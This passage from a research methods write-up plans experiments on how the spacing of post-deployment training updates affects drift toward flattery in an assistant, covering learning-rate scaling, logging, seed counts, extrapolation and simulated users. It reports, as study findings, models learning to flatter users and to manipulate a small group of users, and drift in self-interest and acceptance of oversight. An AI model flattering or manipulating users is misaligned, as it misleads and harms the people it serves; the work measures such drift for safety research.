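Every run should start from the same weights and use the same 12,800 opening messages in the same order. The simulated users should also stay the same, including the language model that plays them, its instructions and its sampling settings. Later messages in a conversation will still differ between runs, because they respond to what the assistant wrote.

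Any learning rate schedule should depend on the number of episodes, not the number of rounds. The 10% cut per round that Williams and colleagues used would reduce the learning rate to less than a billionth of its original value after 200 rounds, but barely change it over two.

### Why the learning rate needs two treatments

If each run takes one step per redeployment at the same learning rate, a run with 2 redeployments takes 2 steps and a run with 200 takes 200. The batched model may then look safe only because training hardly changed it. The researchers should run each schedule twice, once with the learning rate unchanged and once with it scaled up for the larger batches.

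In the flattery example, let each step of the most frequent schedule raise θ by 0.5 · p(1 − p). Scaling multiplies this by 10 for batches of 640 and by 100 for batches of 6,400. Starting from 1% flattery, the expected updates give:

| Redeployments | Final flattery, unscaled | Final flattery, scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15% | 15% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 1.01% | 3.6% |

The unscaled column shows the effect of copying a product's settings while making fewer updates. In the scaled column, the batched runs still drift less, but there the cause is out-of-date data and gradients.

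This example uses plain gradient steps. With Adam, the square-root rule would give multipliers of about 3.2 and 10 instead. If 640 old episodes have an effective sample size of 160, the step-size rule of Huang and colleagues would reduce the multiplier of 3.2 to about 1.6.

Models may move different distances even when the learning rate is scaled. Adam limits the length of each step, so two steps at ten times the learning rate can move a model at most about a tenth as far as 200 steps that all go in the same direction. Researchers should measure how far each model moved and also compare the models at equal distances from the original.

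### Separating old data from large steps

A crossed control varies the age of the data and the size of the steps independently, which gives four runs. Each run uses 12,800 episodes and has the same learning rate summed over its steps. The small-step runs take 200 steps on 64 episodes each, and the large-step runs take 20 steps on 640 episodes each, at ten times the learning rate. Every step in the fresh-data runs uses responses from the current model, while in the old-data runs the researchers replace the served model only twice.

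| Data | Steps | Final flattery, no importance weights | Final flattery, exact importance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Small | 15% | 15% |
| Fresh | Large | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Old | Small | 3.5% | 15% |
| Old | Large | 3.5% | 9.9% |

Smaller steps bring the result closer to the frequent schedule only if the data are fresh or exactly weighted. These effects will be harder to separate in a real experiment. If weighted old data still produce less drift than fresh data, clipping may be suppressing the behaviour, or the old log may contain too few examples of it. If the old data produce a different kind of drift, users may be reacting to the newer models in ways the log doesn't contain.

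### What to log

A final score can't distinguish these explanations, so the researchers need measurements from throughout each run:

| Measurement | How to record it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Policy lag | Number of updates between the model that wrote each response and the model training on it | If lag is near zero but schedules still disagree, off-policy data isn't the cause |
| Divergence between successive served models | Average log(π_new/π_old) on the new model's responses to fixed prompts | A big jump means one update is standing in for many; a small total means the model barely moved |
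| Effective sample size | Share of the batch, plus a count of episodes that show the target behaviour | A low share means a few episodes decide the update; a count of zero means there is nothing to reweight |
| Clipped tokens | Share of all tokens, and share within responses that show the target behaviour | A high share in the second group means clipping is suppressing the drift |
| Rate of the target behaviour | Newest model's answers to fixed test questions, plotted against episodes | A rate that is speeding up means the result depends strongly on the schedule |

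The divergence should use responses from the newer model because the older model rarely shows a behaviour that has just started to spread. If flattery rises from 1% to 10% of responses, the divergence is about 0.14 when measured on the new model's responses. The reverse divergence, which averages log(π_old/π_new) over the old model's responses, is only about 0.07.

If a reward model stands in for users, the study should also log how well the reward model agrees with them. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained small models against a reward model that learned from a stronger language model standing in for a human expert. They correlated the advantages that the reward model and the stronger model gave to the same responses, and the correlation fell as training went on.

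Ye and Benton refreshed the reward model at fixed intervals of a few hundred steps. Their results held up across reasonable interval sizes when the reward model learned from the expert's full written assessments, but a version that learned only from the scores failed within 200 steps of every refresh. The safe interval therefore depends on what the feedback contains.

### Telling drift from noise

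A difference of a few percentage points between two schedules may be noise in the test, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) introduces a way to measure this noise.

His tests of self-interest and of whether a model accepts human oversight each have 30 questions in six phrasings. Another language model decides whether each answer is acceptable, and drift is the change in the share of acceptable answers. Each model answers everything twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so any measured difference is due to chance. On self-interest, the typical difference was about 3 points.

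Kaplan also created drift of known strength by fine-tuning models on 6,000 medical answers and varying the share that were subtly harmful from 0% to 100%. He compared each model with one trained only on correct answers, rather than with the original model, because training on harmless data also changes behaviour. In one case, training on harmless data cut a Llama model's refusals of harmful requests by 19 points.

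A study of batching needs the same kind of control run for every update schedule. For each schedule, the researchers could train a second model with simulated users who rate flattering and accurate answers equally, then subtract its change from the main model's change. Otherwise they might mistake a general side effect of large update steps for a response to user feedback.

#### How small a drift can the test detect?

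The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change that the test would find 80% of the time:

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error.

With 30 questions, this was about 3 points for a reasoning model that gave acceptable answers about 95% of the time. For models with more varied answers, it was between 6.5 and 11 points. Halving it would require four times as many questions. A better judge would help little, since the judge caused only 2–16% of the variability.

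When Kaplan found no drift, he reported how much drift his results couldn't rule out. For a model trained on 75% harmful answers, the result was compatible with a change of up to about 3 points in either direction. Researchers who say that two schedules "drift equally" should give a similar range, because a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the schedules match.

Test conditions also affected that same model's self-interest score, which was only about 1 point below the reference when the model reasoned before answering, but 30 points below with reasoning switched off. Kaplan also found differences of up to about 3 points when he ran the unmodified model on different servers. A study should therefore test all schedules on the same server, with reasoning both on and off. Tests for drift that affects only some users must also include the cues that identify those users.

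#### How many seeds?

Kaplan's error bars come from resampling questions for one trained model, so they don't include variation between training runs. His repeated fine-tunes gave similar results, but reinforcement learning can vary more. Ye and Benton saw significant differences between runs on identical data with different random seeds.

In the flattery example, about two out of three runs with 200 redeployments would end between 9% and 35%, compared with about 3–4% for runs with two redeployments. A few runs that climb early would pull the 200-redeployment average up to about 21%, which is 17 points above the batched average.

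The standard deviation of the frequent runs is about 16 points. Four seeds would give a minimum detectable difference of 2.8 × 16/√4, or about 22 points, which is too coarse. Sixteen seeds would reduce it to about 11. Most of the extra seeds should go to the frequent schedule, since the batched runs vary little.

### Can the results predict a shorter interval?

If a product updates more often than the laboratory can, the researchers have to extrapolate. This can work when each shortening of the interval between updates changes the result by less than the one before.

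The flattery example ends at 12.1% with 40 redeployments and 9.9% with 20. A straight line through these results, plotted against the number of episodes per redeployment, predicts 13.9% for 200 redeployments. The actual figure is 15%, so the estimate is a little low but useful. A line through the results for 2 and 20 redeployments predicts only 10.5%, so two schedules far from the target are much less informative than two fairly close to it. The researchers should also predict the result of a third schedule before running it, to test whether it falls on the line.

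Researchers can't predict deployment simply by rescaling the time axis of a batched run. In the theory of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, the model is released after every update under greedy deploy and after many updates under lazy deploy. Its initial distance from its stable point shrinks polynomially under greedy deploy but by a roughly constant factor per deployment under lazy deploy, so the two curves have different shapes.

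Researchers can't extrapolate from a laboratory study to deployment if a threshold separates the two. They can't use a run that collapses to predict one that stays stable, or a run whose log contains no flattery to estimate how fast flattery would spread. The same is true if clipping stops a behaviour under one update schedule but not the other, or if a large step carries the model past a point where users' preferences change.

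Kaplan varied the share of harmful data rather than the update interval, but his results show that a flat trend can be misleading. With reasoning on, training sets with up to 75% harmful answers moved self-interest by no more than about 2 points, and none of these changes was detectable. At 90%, the drift was about 9 points, so a researcher who stopped at 75% would have had no warning of the jump.

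### The minimum number of redeployments

The stability boundary that Song and colleagues found also limits how far a study can compress its updates. Suppose training stays stable only while the interval S times the learning rate η is at most B. A run of T updates has R = T/S redeployments, so

R = Tη / (Sη) ≥ Tη / B.

The minimum number of redeployments depends on the total learning rate Tη. If the researchers halve η, they can double the interval between redeployments, but they also need twice as many updates to reach the same total, so the minimum stays the same.

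The highest product at which the Llama runs stayed stable was 2.56 × 10⁻⁶. If that limit applied to the 12,800-episode study with 200 small steps, the results would be:

| Learning rate | Total learning rate | Minimum redeployments | Schedules within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 79 | 200 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 | 200 and 20 |

Two redeployments would be too few at either rate, although at the lower rate the run might end before it collapsed.

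A study that represents six months with six rounds of thirty updates would need a learning rate of at most about 8.5 × 10⁻⁸. If the product's rate is higher, the study must use more rounds or represent less training.

These figures come from mathematics training with GRPO, so researchers would have to find B for their own set-up with a few trial runs. The formula also doesn't cover a run that takes one large step per redeployment, because such a run has zero lag. A run within the limit can still give an inaccurate result. The run with 20 redeployments is within the limit at the lower learning rate, but it underestimates the drift in the flattery example by a third.

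The number of deployments also limits what a model can learn. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, without extra assumptions, the number needed to find a near-optimal policy can't be constant, even if each one collects a very large amount of data. The number needed grows with the number of steps in a task. For example, a model that never reaches the second stage of a conversation collects no feedback about the third.

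*Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* reports successful learning on standard simulated tasks with only 5–10 deployments. But that method is designed to reach a high final reward, while a study of drift also needs to reproduce how the policy changes along the way.

### Simulated users or replayed logs?

Simulated users can respond to whatever the current model writes. A replayed log contains only people's reactions to the model they were using, so it can't supply the runs that need fresh data. But logged reactions come from real people, and simulated ones may be wrong in ways that change the drift.

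*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable language models didn't necessarily simulate users more realistically.

Adding the same bonus to every rating would do no harm, because the trainer subtracts a baseline. Generous ratings distort the result when they shrink the difference between the ratings for flattering and accurate answers. Suppose real users give flattering answers 0.9 and accurate ones 0.6, while simulated users give them 0.95 and 0.9. The difference falls from 0.3 to 0.05, so each episode pushes the model a sixth as hard. With 200 redeployments, flattery would then end at 1.2% instead of 15%. Redeploying after every update would not fix this error.

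Simulators can also miss unusual users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) therefore groups users by behavior and compares how common each group is among real and simulated users. This matters for drift because Williams and colleagues found that a model can learn to manipulate a group that makes up only 2% of its users, and a simulation of 12,800 average customers would not reveal that.

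*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that language models told to play a user tend to be predictable and cooperative. It studies how the choice of simulator affects the assistant trained on it. Repeating the main comparison with a second simulator would show whether the effect of batching depends on the simulator.

The best arrangement probably combines real logs with simulated users. The researchers can show simulated users the responses in a real log and check whether they react as the real users did, especially in how much more they reward one kind of answer than another. They can then use the simulator for responses the log lacks. Because the simulator may become less accurate as the model changes, a small group of people should also rate responses from several later versions of the model. These methods don't capture how people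 change after months with an assistant unless the simulated users have a memory and the researchers can calibrate it with data from real long-term users.
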